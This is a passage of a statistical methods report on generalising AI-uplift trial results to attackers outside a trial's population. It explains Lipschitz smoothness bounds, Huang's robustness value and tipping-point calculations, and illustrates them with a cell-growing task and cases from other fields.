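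In the Active Site trial, the fitted odds ratios imply that each standard deviation of laboratory experience raised the chance of growing cells by about 5 percentage points without AI and lowered it by about 4 with AI. That suggests an L of about 5, although neither slope was statistically significant. The slope for nonverbal reasoning was about 16 points without AI, so if a distance combines several traits, either the traits need different weights or L has to be large enough for the steepest slope.

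Data can show that a value of L is too small, but a small dataset may not. Khan and colleagues repeatedly sampled a yeast dataset and checked whether the fitted model changed faster than each value allowed. The model never broke the limit for L = 2 in samples of 1,000 records, but it did in 89% of samples of 10,000. An uplift trial with 153 participants could easily miss a violation.

Outside information can also rule out an L taken from the trial. If attackers three standard deviations away succeed 80% of the time without AI, their success rate is 25 points above the participants', so L must be at least 8. An L of 5 would be inconsistent with that success rate.

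Slopes among participants are an especially poor guide to L on hard tasks. When nearly everyone in a trial fails, success hardly changes with skill, so the estimated L is close to zero. But success may still rise steeply just beyond the trial's limit on experience. In the earlier invented five-step task, the chance of finishing with AI rose from 1% for novices to 33% for partly skilled people. An L estimated from novices alone could rule out that increase.

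Koo and colleagues call their estimate of L a benchmark because it can't show what happens beyond the data. In simulations where the true L was known, their intervals contained the right answer 97% of the time when L was set to half its true value, and 93% when it was set to a quarter. The method therefore tolerated moderate errors in L in these simulations, but a benchmark near zero on a hard task could be wrong by much more than a factor of four.

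They also applied the method to 259 mothers in a farming region of California, to study whether lower pesticide exposure would reduce high blood pressure. Cutting all seven types of pesticide by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the women within the range of the data. Cutting only neonicotinoids by 5% moved a quarter of the women outside that range, because women with high exposure to one pesticide usually had high exposure to others.

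A standard analysis found a benefit from every reduction in neonicotinoids. The slopes in the data suggested an L of about 0.15, meaning the chance of high blood pressure could change by at most 15 percentage points per standard deviation. With that value, the interval included zero for every reduction of 5% or more, and with an L of 0.6 it was almost uninformative. Because it extrapolated, the standard analysis had looked more certain about the larger reductions, although data from fewer women supported them.

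### How much missingness would have to explain

Huang's sensitivity analysis starts from the error noted earlier, p times the gap in uplift between covered and missing attackers, and needs neither distances nor L. Most people have little intuition about the size of this gap, so Huang expresses it as R², the share of the variation in individual uplift that is explained by whether a person is missing.

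1. Let σ² be the variance of individual uplift among all attackers. The gap between the two groups contributes p(1 − p) × gap² to it, so R² = p(1 − p) × gap² / σ².
2. Solving for the gap and multiplying by p gives error = √(R² × σ² × p / (1 − p)).
3. Nobody knows σ², because it includes the missing attackers. The part that the gap doesn't explain, (1 − R²) × σ², is the variation within the two groups. If uplift varies as much among the missing as among the covered, that part equals v, the variance among the covered, so σ² = v / (1 − R²).

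Substituting this into the second step gives

error = √( R² / (1 − R²) × p / (1 − p) × v ).

Huang's full formula includes a factor for uplift varying by a different amount among missing attackers than among trial participants. She recommends first assuming equal variation, then trying other values. The derivation also assumes that whether an attacker is missing is unrelated to the traits used for weighting. This may not be true of skilled attackers, who probably also differ from novices in education.

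The robustness value summarises the result in one number. It is the value r at which a missing share of r and an R² of r would together bring the average effect to zero:

r = a / (1 + a), where a = |estimated effect| / √v.

In the Ugandan cash-grant experiment, the reweighted estimates were 207 extra hours of vocational training and about 7,200 shillings in extra earnings. The robustness value was 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings, so the earnings result is more fragile. To erase the effect on training, 37% of the target population would have to be missing, and being missing would have to explain 37% of the variation in the effect.

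Yet 54% of the target population fell outside the experiment's age range, so at least that share was missing. Fixing p at 0.54 and solving the formula for R² shows that missingness would have to explain about 23% of the variation to erase the effect on training, but only 4% to erase the effect on earnings.

Huang suggests comparing such figures with those for groups that the experiment did include. Being under 18 explained about 18% of the variation in the effect on training and 50% of the variation in the effect on earnings, and under-18s benefited less on both. If the missing people differed from the rest as much as the under-18s did, the training result would probably hold and the earnings result would not.

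### The robustness value for growing cells

Applying the formula to an uplift trial requires v, the variance of AI's effect across individuals, which is hard to estimate because we can't observe the same person both with and without AI. Each participant either succeeds only with AI, fails only with AI, or gets the same result either way. The trial's success rates are consistent with AI helping 44.7% of people and harming 31.2%, which gives the largest possible variance, 0.741. They are also consistent with AI helping 13.6% and harming nobody, which gives the smallest, 0.117.

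Huang uses the largest variance, to be cautious. This gives a = 0.136 / √0.741 = 0.158 and a robustness value of 0.158 / 1.158, or about 0.14. The smallest variance would give a robustness value of 0.28.

An R² of 0.14 describes an extreme case, even though it makes the result seem fragile. If 14% of attackers were missing, AI would have to lower their chance of success by 86 percentage points to bring the average uplift overall to zero. The required R² is small only because individual uplift can vary so much when the outcome is yes-or-no. Analysts should therefore convert R² to percentage points before deciding whether it is plausible.

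With 60% of attackers missing, a much smaller effect would bring the average uplift to zero. AI would have to lower the missing attackers' success by 9 points, which corresponds to an R² of under 2%. Huang's method allows any threshold, and a more useful one for risk assessment is an average high enough to justify stronger safeguards. If that level were 30 points, the missing attackers would have to gain 41 points, and R² would have to be about 2.4%. An attacker who already succeeds 80% of the time can't gain 41 points, so knowing the missing attackers' success rate without AI would help show whether such a gain is possible, which the value of R² would not.

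The formula doesn't restrict success rates to between 0% and 100%. With 60% of attackers missing and an R² of 50%, it gives an error of 105 percentage points, although the worst-case bounds limit the error to 68. Huang prefers her analysis to assumption-free bounds partly because those bounds are often very wide. For a yes-or-no task, however, the analyst should calculate both and discard any result outside the bounds.

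Comparison with observed groups helps less with interpretation here than it did with the Ugandan figures, because the Active Site trial's tests for effect modifiers were too imprecise to be a useful benchmark. They also compared only people who met the two-week limit.

That limit also creates a paradox that Huang describes. If a trial recruits very similar people, their gains may vary little, so v is small and the robustness value is high. The trial then looks more reliable because it left out the people who would have responded differently. Excluding them also increases the missing share and makes missingness explain more of the variation in uplift, but the robustness value doesn't reflect either change. A higher value is therefore not evidence that a narrower trial is better.

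### When every attacker is missing

If the profile includes the intention to cause mass harm, every attacker is missing from the trial, so p equals 1 and Huang's formula is undefined. R² is zero because being missing can't explain any difference between attackers when all of them are missing, and p / (1 − p) divides by zero. Huang notes that no part of the target population then resembles the people in the experiment, so the experiment's results can't indicate how large the effect is in that population.

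Bounds still exist when p equals 1, but they don't depend on the trial's results. Without assumptions, average uplift is between −100 and 100 percentage points. If attackers succeed 80% of the time without AI and AI doesn't lower that rate, it is between 0 and 20 points.

Huang suggests that the analyst would have to reason directly about how much larger or smaller the effect is in the target population. For the cell-growing task, the analyst would write attackers' uplift as 13.6 + δ and ask which values of δ are believable. If the decision changes at 30 points, δ would have to be at least 16.4 to change it. The evidence on persistence, secrecy and risk tolerance gives reasons for δ to be positive or negative, but no trial has measured it.

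If the analyst leaves intention out of the profile, some attackers count as covered but may gain more or less than volunteers with the same measured traits. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) develops bounds for cases where unmeasured traits make people with the same profile respond differently. An analyst who uses these bounds would need to replace the covered attackers' 13.6 points with a range before adding the missing attackers.

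### What the analyst has to defend

Each method in this section replaces a precise guess about the missing attackers with a weaker assumption. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

| Method | What the analyst has to defend | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | The missing share | The trial's rules and several threat models |
| Ruling out harm | AI doesn't lower the missing attackers' average success | Trials that give skilled people AI |
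| Known success without AI | The rate applies to attackers as well as to the people measured | Records of skilled people attempting the task |
| Smoothness bounds | The measure of distance, and L beyond the trial's data | Slopes among participants, which may be too shallow |
| Huang's analysis | The missing share, R², and how much uplift varies among the missing | Differences between groups inside the trial |

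All of these ranges also assume that covered attackers gain as much as participants with the same profile. Lu and Basu's multiplier can express any of them. In the cell-growing example, an uplift of 0 to 20 points among the missing attackers corresponds to a multiplier between 0 and about 1.5.

A report should give the covered attackers' uplift and its confidence interval separately, since the trial measured only that part. It should then add one assumption at a time, so that a reader who rejects an assumption can use the range calculated before it was added. For the cell-growing task, a reader who accepts the 80% success rate but doubts that AI is harmless to skilled people would use −43 to 17 points. Accepting both assumptions would not change the upper limit.

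The missing share should also have a range. If it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, the narrowest bounds widen to 3 to 19 points, from 5 to 17. The analyst should choose the assumptions and the values of L before seeing which ones give a convenient answer.

The middle of a range isn't a best estimate. The midpoint of 5 to 65 is 35 points, but nothing in the trial makes 35 more likely than 10 or 60. A decision-maker who needs one figure would learn more from the tipping point, the uplift among missing attackers at which the decision would change:

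(threshold − (1 − p) × covered uplift) / p.

With a threshold of 25 points and 60% of attackers missing, this is a gain of about 33 points. People who know the laboratory work can debate whether a skilled attacker could gain that much from a particular AI model, even if they don't know what R² or a Lipschitz constant is.
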